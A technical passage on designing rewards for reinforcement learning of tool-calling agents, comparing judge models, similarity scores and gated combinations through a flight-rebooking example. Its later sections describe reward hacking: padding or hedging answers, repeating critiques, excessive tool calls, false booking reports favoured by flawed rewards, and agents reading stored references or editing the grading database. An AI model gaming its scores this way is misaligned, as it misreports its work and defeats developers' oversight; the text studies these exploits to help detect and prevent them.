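Mahmoud and colleagues then trained one 7B model with a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the model had just started to get credit for and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions with the weaker judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. So even the stronger judge gave substantial undeserved credit for new behaviour, but the problem didn't grow.

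The most common error was to give credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. That mistake is easy to make with a criterion such as "gives the new date and says that the cabin is unchanged", and splitting the criterion in two should help.

Using a stronger judge didn't make up for what the rubrics left out. Gupta and Joshi quote a comparison in which other strong judges, working without a rubric, preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts to those of the model trained with the strong judge. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A panel of language models is an imperfect standard, but the direction of the result is plausible because most criteria reward including something and few penalize adding something false. The flight agent's rubric should also include a criterion like "makes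 no false statement about the booking".

### When similarity is still the better choice

Similarity scores take much less compute than a judge. Each of Lyu and colleagues' runs produced 76,800 responses, and the judge had to process every one. With a ten-item rubric and a separate call for each item, that would be 768,000 calls per run. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes in its practical advice on training that a rule-based score takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time. Embedding scores need a second model, but it is usually small and processes each text only once.

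A similarity score can also be more reliable than a very small judge. When Wang, Brahman and colleagues asked models with at most 8 billion parameters to pick the best of four responses directly, average accuracy was 17% to 21%, depending on how they asked, below the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy was this low partly because ties and badly formatted verdicts counted as wrong. The judges also had no reference answer, so the result doesn't show that small verifiers like xVerify, which compare an answer with a reference, are unreliable. But a developer who can run only a small general-purpose judge should audit it as carefully as a similarity score.

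The fairest way to compare a similarity score with a judge is to run both on the same labelled rollouts. If similarity has a win rate of 0.85 and the judge 0.88, an audit of 100 prompts is too small to distinguish them reliably, and the cheaper score is a sensible choice. Win rates are most likely to be this close for long answers with good references, like those in Chang and colleagues' experiment. If similarity has a win rate of 0.60 and the judge 0.90, the judge is probably worth its cost.

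For the message confirming the new flight, similarity will probably fail because the message's correctness depends so heavily on one date. Before paying for a judge, the developer can have a program extract the date and booking code from the message and compare them with the booking record. Similarity then only has to grade the rest of the wording, and the developer can repeat the audit on messages that pass the exact check.

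## Combining the exact and soft scores into one reward

GRPO ranks rollouts by a single reward, so a program must combine its scores for the flight agent's tool call and message into one number. It can add the two scores, or count the message score only if the call is correct. It can also use the exact score by default and switch to similarity when the exact score is close to zero. These methods differ most when the two scores disagree, for example when the agent moves the flight to the wrong day but sends a message that closely matches the reference.

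### Adding the scores

A weighted sum is the simplest combination:

$$R = w_c\, s_{\text{call}} + w_m\, s_{\text{msg}}$$

Here $s_{\text{call}}$ is 1 if the call matches the reference and 0 otherwise, $s_{\text{msg}}$ is the message's token F1, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose both weights are 0.5. In one rollout, the agent books 11 December instead of 10 December and writes "Your flight has been moved to 11 December". This message has a token F1 of 0.875, so the reward is 0.44. In another, the agent correctly books 10 December and writes "Done, you now fly on the 10th". That message shares no words with the reference, so the reward is 0.50.

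The correct booking scores only 0.06 higher, and the two tie if the agent books 11 December but tells the traveller it's the 10th. The false message matches the reference perfectly, so the rollout earns 0.50, the same as the correct booking. Giving the call more than half of the weight prevents such ties, because a correct call then earns at least $w_c$, which is more than $w_m$, the most a wrong call can earn.

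The weights make no difference if every call in the group is wrong. The reference message describes what a correct agent would have done, so after a wrong booking, the message closest to the reference is false. Suppose the correct date is 10 December, but all four rollouts book the 11th. Two report this truthfully and two claim they booked the 10th. The rewards are 0.44, 0.44, 0.50 and 0.50, which GRPO turns into advantages of −1, −1, 1 and 1. Any positive weight on the message, however small, gives the same advantages. Training would therefore push the agent to report the booking it should have made instead of the one it made.

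### Paying for the message only if the call is correct

Gating removes this incentive. Earlier sections described gating within a single call, where arguments earn credit only if the tool is right. The same idea works across the two kinds of output:

$$R = s_{\text{call}}\,(0.5 + 0.5\, s_{\text{msg}})$$

The table compares this rule with the weighted sum and with simply multiplying the two scores.

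| Day booked | Message | Token F1 | Sum | Gated | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December | Your flight has been moved to 10 December | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 December | Done, you now fly on the 10th | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 December | Your flight has been moved to 11 December (false) | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 11 December | Your flight has been moved to 10 December (false) | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
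| 11 December | Your flight has been moved to 11 December | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |

The plain product is too harsh, because a correct booking with a true but unusual message gets no more reward than a wrong booking. The gated rule avoids this by giving 0.5 for a correct call alone. No way of combining the scores can fix the third row, where a false message after a correct booking scores higher than the true one in the second row, because that error comes from token F1.

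Gating also gives the agent fewer chances to learn about its messages, because GRPO can compare two messages only if both follow a correct call. With eight rollouts per prompt, at least two calls are correct in 96% of groups if the agent succeeds half the time, but in only 19% if it succeeds 10% of the time. An agent that rarely gets the call right will therefore learn to write good messages only late in training.

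### ARC's gated reward

The most direct evidence on gating comes from Tong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARC*, who trained Qwen3-8B to use tools while keeping the user informed. The model writes anything meant for the user between a pair of markers, and the reward adds three scores:

$$R = R_{\text{fmt}} + R_{\text{tool}} + R_{\text{ans}}$$

The format score is 1 if the output contains at least one well-formed call or message and its markers are properly paired. The tool score is 1 if the tool, the argument names and all the values match the reference, and it can fall to −1 for an incorrect call. A judge model scores the message 0, 0.5 or 1, but this score counts only if the tool score is 1. A correct call earns a total of 3 if the message scores 1, and 2 if the message scores 0. A well-formed call with a tool score of −1 earns 0 regardless of the message.

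Tong and colleagues compared this reward with two simpler ones. Both gave credit for the message regardless of the call, and one also gave partial credit for approximately correct calls.

| Reward | τ-bench | τ²-bench | Reasoning | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for calls, ungated judge | 30.92 | 29.16 | 33.19 | 24.90 |
| Exact match for calls, ungated judge | 37.31 | 31.94 | 36.24 | 27.89 |
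| Exact match with penalties, gated judge | 43.93 | 36.49 | 29.60 | 27.98 |

Exact matching beat partial credit on τ-bench by more than six points, whereas most of the comparisons described earlier favoured partial credit. Partial credit may have helped less here because its main benefit is breaking ties between failed calls, and the judge's score already breaks many of those ties. The model had also had supervised training on 57,900 examples, so it probably got a fair share of calls completely right from the start.

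The last step changes both the penalty and the gate, and their effects overlap. Without either, a wrong call with an excellent message earns 0 + 1 and a correct call with a useless message earns 1 + 0, the same tie as in the flight example. Either change alone would break the tie. With only the penalty, for example, the wrong call would earn −1 + 1 = 0. The experiment therefore can't show which change raised the τ-bench score, or whether one would have been enough.

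The penalty may also make the agent more cautious. The paper doesn't specify which outputs get a tool score of 0. If making no call is one of them, it adds 0 to the format score, while a call that is correct with probability $p$ and comes with a perfect message adds $2p - (1-p)$ on average. The agent should then call the tool only if it is right more than a third of the time. That threshold seems reasonable for a tool that changes bookings, and may even be too low.

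Tool use improved, but reasoning got worse. The average score on mathematics and science questions fell from 36.24 to 29.60, which was lower than even the partial-credit version's score, and the average over all tests barely changed. Tong and colleagues accept this because they wanted answers grounded in correct tool calls. An airline would probably accept it too, but a developer of a general assistant might not.

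These differences are less certain than they look, because the comparison of rewards includes no measure of how much scores vary between training runs. The full method averaged 47.00 on τ-bench in the main run, but its airline and retail averages over three training runs have a mean of 41.49. That 5.5-point gap is nearly as large as the 6.6-point difference between the second and third rewards.

### The judge still matters behind a gate

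Tong and colleagues also kept the gated reward fixed and changed only the judge:

| Judge | τ-bench | τ²-bench | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 43.93 | 36.49 | 29.60 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 35.22 | 30.70 | 29.27 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.69 | 22.55 | 27.97 |

Surprisingly, a judge that scores messages only after a correct call can change tool use by 18 points. This may be partly because the judge's score provides the whole training signal when every rollout in a group has the correct call and format. A poor judge could therefore do the most damage on prompts that the agent already handles well.

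The test may also favour the largest judge, Qwen3-235B. In both τ-bench and τ²-bench, a language model plays the customer, and Tong and colleagues used Qwen3-235B for this role too. An agent trained on that model's scores may have learned to write messages that the model also handles well as a customer. Repeating the tests with a different simulated customer would show how much of the 18 points remains. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the largest judge is from an older generation than the other two.

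### Turns that need only a call or only a message

Many turns require only a tool call or only a message, so a combined reward needs a rule for them. When the traveller gives no date, the agent should ask for one without making a call. After the booking system confirms the change, the agent only has to write a message.

Ni and colleagues score either the calls or the text. If $f$ is 1 for a correctly formatted output and 0 otherwise, their total reward is

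$$R = (f - 1) + f\,(R_{\text{fc}} + R_{\text{response}})$$

Here $R_{\text{fc}}$ is the call similarity described earlier, and $R_{\text{response}}$ is the ROUGE-L score of a text-only reply. The paper states that the total never exceeds 1, which is true only if the two scores never both count for the same output. That condition fits the flight agent, which sends its call and its message separately.

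But this reward gives the agent little reason to choose the right kind of output. After the booking, the message "Done, you now fly on the 10th" has a ROUGE-L score of 0. An unnecessary second call would also score 0, so GRPO would treat the true message and the unnecessary call as equally bad. A base reward for choosing the right kind of output would fix this. For example, the agent could get 0.5 for sending a message when the reference is a message, and up to 0.5 more for the message's content.

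Gates have a similar weakness. If the gate opens only when the agent makes a correct call, a clarifying question such as "Which date would you like?" never earns any reward. When the reference for a turn contains no call, the gate should open if the agent makes no call either.

Sometimes a call and a question are both reasonable, as when an agent could either move a flight at once or first ask the traveller to confirm. If both kinds of rollout are in the same GRPO group, they are compared on scores that measure different things, and a judge that tends to score questions highly will push the agent towards asking them. Tong and colleagues add an instruction to each training prompt, such as to clarify first or to answer directly, so that all rollouts in a group attempt the same kind of response. They remove the instruction after training.

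With the reward unchanged, these instructions raised the τ-bench average from 35.81 to 43.93. Over three training runs, they raised average tool-use performance from 34.74 to 37.53 with GRPO but made almost no difference with DAPO. So the benefit seems real for GRPO, though smaller than in the single-run figures.

### A reward with exact match, similarity and a fallback

Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger*, combine most of these ideas in one reward. They train an agent to recover from failed calls. To make each training example, they break a correct conversation, for example by giving a call a bad argument or placing it too early, and the tool returns an error. The agent has to write a short reflection on what went wrong and then make the corrected call. Some examples also require a final message.

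The program scores each part separately. The call score is 1 if the agent's calls match the reference calls one to one, in any order, with identical names and arguments, and 0 otherwise. The reflection and the final message each get a similarity score between 0 and 1. The paper calls this "semantic similarity", but neither it nor the documentation of the published code, MeiGen-AI's *Tool-Reflection-Bench*, explains how to compute it. To reproduce the reward, a developer would have to look for the function in the code.

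The program then takes a weighted average over the parts that the reference contains:

$$S = \frac{w_r I_r\, s_{\text{ref}} + w_c I_c\, s_{\text{call}} + w_f I_f\, s_{\text{final}}}{w_r I_r + w_c I_c + w_f I_f}$$

Each $I$ is 1 if the reference has that part and 0 if not. MeiGen-AI weights the reflection at 0.1, the call at 0.7 and the final message at 0.2. The flight example has no reflection, so the call counts for 7/9 and the message for 2/9. With token F1 as the similarity, the correct booking reported as "Done, you now fly on the 10th" gets 0.78, and the wrong booking with the "11 December" message gets 0.19. That gap is much safer than the one between 0.50 and 0.44.

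Dividing by the total weight of the active parts keeps the best possible score at 1 for every prompt, so rewards are easier to compare across prompts. But it has almost no effect on GRPO, because all rollouts for a prompt have the same divisor and standardizing the rewards cancels it. It matters only where the program compares a reward with a fixed threshold, or in variants such as Dr. GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation.

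### The penalty factor

Su and colleagues next multiply $S$ by a factor $F$ between 0 and 1:

$$R_{\text{core}} = S \cdot F, \qquad F = \max(0,\; 1 - \lambda\, r\, P)$$

$P$ adds up penalties for missing parts, parts not in the reference, and a wrong number of calls. The constant $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. If all the calls are correct, $r$ can be less than 1, which softens the penalty. Otherwise, $r$ is 1. The paper gives no values for these constants.

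When the agent makes extra calls, the penalty factor can reduce only the reward from the reflection and message, because the call score is already 0. For example, if the agent makes two calls when the reference has one, the one-to-one pairing fails.

The penalty factor $F$ is more useful when a message is missing. Suppose two agents make the same correct call, but one sends no message and the other writes "Done, you now fly on the 10th". Token F1 is 0 for both, so $S$ is 0.78 for both and only $F$ makes their rewards differ. If $\lambda = 1$, $r = 0.5$ and the penalty for a missing message is 0.2, then $F$ is 0.9 for the silent agent and its reward falls to 0.70.

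Su and colleagues credit this factor with more than its formula can do. In one case study, an agent tries to arrange a transfer to a hotel before booking the hotel, and they write that the factor penalizes the broken dependency. But no term in $F$ depends on the order of calls, and the exact match ignores order too, so an agent that put all the right calls in the wrong order within one output would get full credit for them.

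### When the fallback pays more for a worse output

Early in training most calls are wrong, so many core rewards are close to zero. If $R_{\text{core}}$ is below a threshold $\varepsilon$, the program replaces it with a small reward for the similarity of the whole output to the whole reference:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{core}} & R_{\text{core}} \ge \varepsilon \\ w_b \cdot \text{Sim}(\text{output}, \text{reference}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

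MeiGen-AI sets $w_b$ to 0.15. Neither the documentation nor the paper gives the threshold. (The "epsilon" of 0.2 in their training settings is the clipping range, which limits the size of each update.)

If the threshold is below 0.15, an output that just misses it can earn more than one that just clears it. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the similarity is token F1, and two rollouts both book 11 December by mistake. One truthfully writes "Your new travel date is 11 December", which shares two words with the reference message and has an F1 of 4/15. Its core reward is 2/9 × 4/15 = 0.059, which clears the threshold. The other falsely writes "Done, you now fly on the 10th". Its core reward is 0, so the program compares the whole output with the reference. After clean-up, the JSON call has nine words, and eight match. The F1 of the whole output is 16/32 = 0.5, so the false report earns 0.15 × 0.5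 = 0.075, more than the true one.

With $\varepsilon = 0.15$, both rollouts would use the fallback and receive 0.091 and 0.075, in the right order. A threshold of at least $w_b$ rules out such reversals, because every output above the threshold then receives at least the fallback's maximum reward. With the published weight of 0.15, the design prevents them only if $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.15. A rule meant to catch rewards "close to zero" would naturally use a much smaller value, so $\varepsilon$ is worth checking before reusing the design.

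Even with a safe threshold, the fallback can still rank outputs incorrectly, because it scores them by text similarity, which has all the faults described in earlier sections. The small weight of 0.15 doesn't protect against these faults if every output in the group uses the fallback.

Su and colleagues also filter out groups whose rewards vary too little, but they don't state the minimum variance. Fallback rewards lie between 0 and 0.15, so the variance of a group that contains nothing else is at most $0.075^2$, or about 0.0056. If the minimum is higher than that, the filter discards all such groups, even though the fallback was meant to make them useful for training.

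The proof in the paper's appendix that the fallback keeps the training signal from vanishing covers only the average squared size of the reward multiplied by the gradient, before GRPO subtracts the group mean. A reward of 0.1 for every output would satisfy the same condition but teach the model nothing.

A better fallback would score the call's structure instead of its text. The program could give partial credit for the right tool and each right argument, and cap that credit below the lowest reward a correct call can earn. Failed calls would still differ in reward, but a message that resembles the reference would never raise a wrong call's reward.

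### What the combined reward achieved

Training improved all three models that Su and colleagues tested. On BFCL's multi-turn conversations, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 11.00% to 14.88% (from 88 to 119 correct out of 800), and Qwen3-4B's rose from 16.25% to 20.75%. Qwen2.5-7B gained most in ordinary conversations and in those where the user leaves out a parameter. It gained less when a function was missing, which fits training that focuses on repairing arguments.

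BFCL compares the state of the simulated system after each turn, so these gains don't depend on matching stored text. Results on the study's own test of 1,000 broken calls do depend on such matching. On that test, the share of calls repaired at the first attempt rose from 2.4% to 9.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.7% to 4.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 9.6% to 14.9% for Qwen3-4B. GPT-4.1-mini repaired 3.1%. Such a low score from a capable model suggests that many of these tasks have valid repairs that the reference doesn't include. If so, part of the improvement comes from the models learning which repair the dataset expects.

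With five attempts, Llama-3.1-8B repaired 26.4% of the calls after reinforcement learning, compared with 16.9% after supervised fine-tuning and 12.6% with only a prompt to reflect before correcting the call.

The experiments compare training algorithms and never remove a part of the reward, so they don't show whether the similarity scores, the penalty factor or the fallback helped. Qwen2.5-7B reached 13.75% on BFCL with plain DAPO and 13.25% with GSPO, which limits updates for whole outputs instead of single tokens. Combining the two gave 14.88%, about one point more than DAPO alone. The rest of the gain came from something the runs had in common, such as the training data or the reward. Because exact match has a weight of 0.7, a plain binary reward for the call might have done nearly as well, which would have been easy to test.

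### Standardizing before or after adding

All of these rewards combine the scores and then standardize the total, which can hide which part of a rollout was good. The following group uses equal weights and token F1, as before. In the first two rollouts, the agent books the correct day and reports it truthfully. In the last two, it books 11 December but says it booked the 10th.

| Call | Message F1 | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Gated reward | Advantage from the gated reward |
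|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ("Done, you now fly on the 10th") | 0.50 | −0.58 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.29 ("You now fly on 10 December") | 0.64 | 1.73 | 0.64 | 1.23 |
| 0 | 1 (false) | 0.50 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.98 |
| 0 | 1 (false) | 0.50 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.98 |

Under the weighted sum, the first rollout gets the same negative advantage as the two that misbooked the flight and misinformed the traveller. The two scores pull in opposite directions and cancel out, which leaves a small standard deviation. Dividing by it then turns a difference of 0.14 between two true messages into most of the training signal. In general, the variance of the sum is

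$$\sigma^2 = w_c^2\sigma_c^2 + w_m^2\sigma_m^2 + 2\,w_c w_m\,\rho\,\sigma_c\sigma_m$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores within the group. The more negative the correlation, the smaller the total variance and the more GRPO enlarges whatever is left.

Adding the scores before standardizing the sum can also hide how much better one rollout is than another. Suppose a group has two rollouts whose messages score the same, but one has a better tool call. The advantages are 1 and −1. If the better rollout also had a better message, they would still be 1 and −1, because standardizing removes the size of the gap.

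GDPO, a variant of GRPO designed for rewards with several parts, standardizes each score separately within the group, adds the results and then rescales the totals across the whole batch. Before rescaling, the better rollout gets 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, so improving both parts counts for more than improving one. The four rewards for the video role-playing agent described earlier were also standardized separately.

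Separate standardization doesn't rescue the group in the table. With equal weights, the four rollouts would get −0.15, 0.18, −0.01 and −0.01, so the correct booking with the terse message would now rank last. It can also make matters worse when the soft score is mostly noise:

| Call | Message score | Add, then standardize | Standardize, then average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.09 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0 |
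| 0 | 0.5 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.4 | −1.09 | −1 |

If the program adds the scores before standardizing, both correct calls get a clearly positive advantage. If it standardizes each score first, a 0.1 difference in message similarity counts as much as the difference between a correct and a wrong booking, and the second and third rollouts get the same advantage. This may partly explain why extra weight on BERTScore lowered the role-playing agent's ratings.

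Standardizing each score separately therefore makes most sense when small differences in every score are meaningful, as with two exact checks. With an exact call score and a rough similarity score, adding the two before standardizing at least keeps the rough score's influence in proportion to its actual spread whenever the calls differ.

### A reward for the flight agent

Most of the trouble in these examples comes from comparing the message with a stored reference, even after the agent has done something else. The extraction check suggested in the previous section avoids this, provided the program uses the booking record as it stands after the call:

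$$R = 0.7\, s_{\text{call}} + 0.3\, s_{\text{true}}$$

Here $s_{\text{true}}$ is 1 if the message gives the date now on the booking and 0 if it gives another date or none. A correct booking earns 1 with any true message and 0.7 with a false one. A wrong booking earns 0.3 with a true message and 0 with a false one. A true message about a wrong booking still earns some reward because it lets the traveller notice the mistake and ask for a correction.

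This sum needs no gate because a false message earns nothing after either booking. Its weak point is the extraction step, because a program that can't read "the 10th" as 10 December would reject a true message. The developer should therefore test the program on real messages before training.

If the tone or completeness of messages also matters, a similarity score or a judge can add a bonus of at most 0.1 when both exact checks pass. The program should round this bonus or use a larger $\epsilon$, as described earlier, so that GRPO doesn't enlarge trivial differences in wording.

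The agent sends its call and its message in separate outputs, so the developer could also keep the two scores separate. The call score would set the advantage for the call's tokens, and the message score would set it for the message's tokens. If an agent made a perfect call and then gave the wrong date, training would discourage only the message. This works only if the message score depends on the information the agent had when it wrote the message, which is true of a check against the booking record but not of similarity to a fixed reference.

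## How agents exploit these scores and how to notice

The exploit an agent finds depends on what the score rewards and what it leaves unconstrained. The reward curve usually looks normal while an agent exploits the score, so the developer has to watch other numbers, such as answer length and the number of tool calls per task.

### Recall pays for length

Recall is the share of the reference that appears in the output. Extra words can't lower it, so an agent can raise it by writing more. In *MaskSearch*, Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025) tried token recall as the answer reward for a 7B search agent. The agent padded its answers with irrelevant text, and a judge model rated them well below answers from agents trained with other rewards.

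Wu and colleagues then subtracted a penalty for length:

$$R = \text{recall} - 0.2 \cdot \min\left(\max\left(\log_2 \frac{|y|}{8\,|g|},\; 0\right),\; 4\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the answer and $|g|$ the length of the reference. Answers became much shorter, but the agent began listing several candidates. It could do this because the formula penalizes only answers more than eight times as long as the reference. Suppose the traveller asks for the new date and the reference is "10 December 2026". If length is measured in words, an agent that writes every number from 1 to 31 and then "December 2026" uses 33 words, loses 0.09 and earns 0.91. An agent that gives a single wrong date, "11 December 2026", earns 0.67. A stricter allowance would stop this, but one below about three times the reference length would also penalize the correct answer "Your new flight is on 10 December 2026".

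Replacing recall with a judge's verdict improved results by 34.71 and 19.48 points over the other two rewards. The same model was apparently the judge in both training and this comparison, so the true gain may be smaller.

Token F1 counts extra words against the answer, and the list of 31 days earns only 0.17. But F1 still pays for short lists. Suppose the agent has narrowed a question down to $k$ equally likely answers of the same length that share no words. Naming one of them earns $1/k$ on average. Naming all of them earns

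$$F_1 = \frac{2}{k+1}$$

which is always more if $k$ is at least 2. With Paris and London equally likely, "Paris, London" earns 0.67 and a single guess averages 0.50. If the candidates aren't equally likely, adding the second still pays when it is more than half as likely as the first. A held-out test that also uses F1 would record this hedging as progress, while exact match would fall. The developer can give 0 to any answer with more than one candidate, but then questions with several correct answers, such as "Which cities does my flight stop in?", need a separate rule.

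A longer response doesn't prove that an agent is exploiting the score. In *R1-Searcher* (2025), training on F1 led to longer responses than training on exact match, but also to better test results. Those responses include reasoning and searches as well as the final answer. In *MaskSearch*, the padding was in the final answer, and *ZeroSearch* also reported very long final answers, so it helps to plot the length of the final answer separately.

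### A critic that learned to repeat itself

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, had problems first with recall and then with F1 when rewarding a model that reads two answers to a question, critiques them and picks the better one. The model earns 1 for the right choice, plus a bonus if its critiques resemble a person's. To compare them, another language model extracts the points made in each set of critiques and matches them.

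When recall measured the match, the model wrote too many critiques, and its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. Recall had done better than F1 in a test on fixed outputs. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand, recall gave the right verdict on 46 and F1 on 42, with Gemini 2.5 Pro matching all the points.

Wang and colleagues switched to F1 and trained longer, using a second model to predict the reward where no human critique existed. Late in training, responses again became far too long, with the model repeating identical critiques. Its bonus rose while its reward for choosing the right answer fell. The paper gives no figures for either episode.

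F1 can reward repetition if the matching model counts every copy as another match. Suppose a person made two points and the agent makes four, one of which matches. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.33, below the 0.5 needed for the bonus. If the agent repeats the matching point nine more times, precision rises to 10/13 and F1 to 0.61. In the published formula, the bonus counts only if the choice is right, so this gating doesn't seem to have been enough to prevent the exploit.

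The fix was to instruct the matching model to check for repeated arguments first. This should catch exact copies, but the model being scored could still make one point in ten different wordings. Plotting the share of repeated sentences in each output is easy and would probably have revealed the problem early.

### Calling every tool

Rewarding recall causes the same problem with tool calls. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer chemistry questions with tools for tasks such as looking up a compound's molecular weight. The questions need 3.15 calls on average. One reward was recall, the share of reference calls that the agent made with the right arguments, so extra calls carried no penalty. Another was F1, which extra calls lower. The table shows the results after 100 training steps.

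| Measure | Trained on recall | Trained on F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per question | 18.33 | 3.06 |
| Calls that repeat a tool already used | 49.6% | 1.1% |
| Reference tools that the agent called | 98.25% | 89.98% |
| Calls that match a reference tool | 19.70% | 94.33% |
| Questions with no answer before the limit | 97.0% | 0% |

The agent trained on recall almost never answered. Its reward depended only on its tool calls, and answering ended the episode, so it could make no more matching calls. This differs from the answer avoidance described earlier, where the reward did depend on the answer.

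Using F1 fixed the problem but lowered recall by eight points. That loss is worth accepting in chemistry, where most extra calls are lookups, and even more so for an airline, where 18 calls to `change_flight` could do real damage. The problem is also easy to spot in logs, which show an average of 18 calls on questions that need three.

Dariani and colleagues also tried adding an answer score, the share of the tools' return values that appeared word for word in the final message. Only 57% of the numeric values matched exactly, although 92% were within 1%. The extra score therefore added mostly noise, and training was less stable than with the other F1 rewards.

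### Bonuses for plausible steps

Rewards that score each step of a rollout without comparing it with a reference can give credit to calls that look sensible but achieve nothing. In the earlier airport example from Ni and colleagues, one such reward, SWiRL, gave a needless second lookup 1.0 because the call was valid and fitted the latest question. Sim-RL gave it 0.0 because the reference was a written answer. An agent trained on SWiRL could learn to make simple lookups for easy credit.

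This is a single example from Sim-RL's developers, who didn't measure how often it happened. Their model scored 51.10 on BFCL after training with the SWiRL reward and 51.70 with Sim-RL. The gap on ACEBench was wider, at 40.3 with SWiRL and 53.0 with Sim-RL, but no evidence links it to redundant calls.

Sim-RL would also penalize a harmless lookup, even a useful one. Suppose the traveller comes back after two hours and asks which seat they have. The airline may have changed it, so a careful agent reads the booking again. If the reference for that turn is a message, this lookup scores 0, just as a needless one would.

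The small penalty per call suggested earlier would allow such checks if the reward covers the whole task. If the penalty is 0.02 and success is worth 1, a check raises the expected reward whenever it prevents a failure more than once in 50 times. But GRPO can magnify this penalty. If four rollouts succeed and one of them includes an extra lookup, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.98, and the rollout with the lookup gets an advantage of −1.73, as if it had failed. Setting $\epsilon$ to 0.05, as described earlier, reduces this to −0.26.

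Another approach is to reward a step only if the outcome is good. *SIGHT* (2026) gives a search agent a bonus of 0.1 for searching, but only if its answer has a token F1 above 0. A wrong answer can easily qualify. If the correct date is 10 December 2026, "11 December 2026" scores above 0 because the month and year match. *SIGHT* also adds 0.2 if the passages the agent marks as evidence contain the correct answer, even when its final answer is wrong. An agent could earn this by marking everything it retrieved.

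*Teaching an LLM to Explore* (Alshehri, 2026) shows that reward can rise while exact-match accuracy falls when a bonus isn't tied to the outcome. An 8B model answered questions by choosing which documents to open. Its reward was token F1 plus 0.2 for each relevant document it opened, up to 0.4. The average reward rose from 0.08 to 0.20 during training, but exact matches on 200 held-out questions fell from 13 before reinforcement learning to 2 afterwards.

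Alshehri removed the bonus, which brought exact matches back to 13, and then read the outputs. Half were status reports such as "Chunk 4 has been opened" instead of answers. For a third run, Alshehri gave 0 to answers that began with phrases such as "chunk", "I've" or "based on", and added an instruction to the prompt not to write status reports. Exact matches rose to 17, and the model answered 99.5% of the questions.

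The change to the prompt probably mattered more than the new rule. A status report usually shares no words with the reference, so its F1 was already about 0 and the rule could hardly lower it. The rule also rejects correct answers such as the film title "I've Loved You So Long". Each reward had only one run. None of the trained models did as well as a simple word-overlap program, which got 44 exact matches.

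### Copying the request and imitating a style

Similarity scores can reward an agent for repeating text it has already seen. In *SAGE* (2025), an agent rewrote search queries and earned a reward based on how well the search engine ranked the results. The search engine already worked well with the original queries, so the agent learned to copy them. *SAGE* added a penalty for outputs identical to the input. However, the agent can avoid the penalty by changing one word, and the penalty also applies when the original query is the best one.

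The flight agent could do something similar. If the traveller writes "Move my flight to 10 December", an agent that repeats those words gets a token F1 of 0.57 against the reference "Your flight has been moved to 10 December". The true message "Done, you now fly on the 10th" scores 0. Before training, the developer can score every user's request as if it were the agent's answer. If many requests score higher than correct messages, the reward needs changing.

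An agent can also learn the style of a good answer without its content. The clearest measurements of this come from rubrics, many of which repeat general criteria such as "well-organized" across thousands of prompts. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Dropout* that a model could satisfy that criterion by opening every answer with a neat bulleted summary, whatever the summary contained. In their experiments, outputs became less varied and more like templates late in training.

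Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which a judge gave undeserved credit for a rubric criterion. In 36.0%, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29.4%, the answer mentioned a related idea or the right topic but not the required point. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. A developer can therefore look for these errors in a small sample before training.

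To fix this, Yang and colleagues leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion counts every time. All rollouts for a prompt share the same selection, which keeps their scores comparable. The method needs no extra calls to the judge. But if two criteria measure nearly the same thing, dropping one leaves the other in place, so the developer also has to group similar criteria and drop them together.

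### Exploiting an exact check

Exact checks leave less room for these tricks, but an agent can exploit them if it can reach the grader. An agent that can read files might find the stored reference, and one that can write to the test database might edit the target state instead of moving the flight.

The developer should keep the reference and the grading program on a separate machine that none of the agent's tools can reach, and copy the final database there for comparison. This adds some delay and engineering work to every rollout. Searching the tool logs for attempts to open the grader's files is also useful, because a failed attempt does not change the reward.

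The reference can also be incomplete. If the target state lists the date and cabin but not the fare, an agent that always picks the most expensive economy ticket can still earn the full reward. Comparing every field in the database catches this, but it also rejects harmless differences such as the time of the change, so someone has to decide which fields may vary.

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes a case in which the pass rate rose while play got worse. In Wordle, a player tries to find a secret word in as few guesses as possible. The researcher deliberately trained a small model to imitate a script that collected points for partial clues. The share of games the model solved rose from 0.530 to 0.645, so a developer who looked only at that number would have chosen the trained model. But a score that also rewarded solving games quickly fell from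 0.245 to 0.207.

Agents don't exploit every flaw. In the same experiment, the researcher first tried seven times to produce the exploit through GRPO, and it never lasted. In the early attempts, collecting clues scored only 0.03 to 0.04 higher than playing well. Later the advantage was about 1.2, and the model started to exploit it during training but had stopped by the end. The study used one random seed and a model with half a billion parameters, so a larger model might behave differently.

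### Improvement followed by decline

An exploit often appears after a period of real improvement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a fixed reward model in place of human raters and training other reward models on its preferences. As they optimized a language model against one of these other reward models, the score from the fixed model first rose and then fell. The rise followed the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the language model's output probabilities have moved from where they started.

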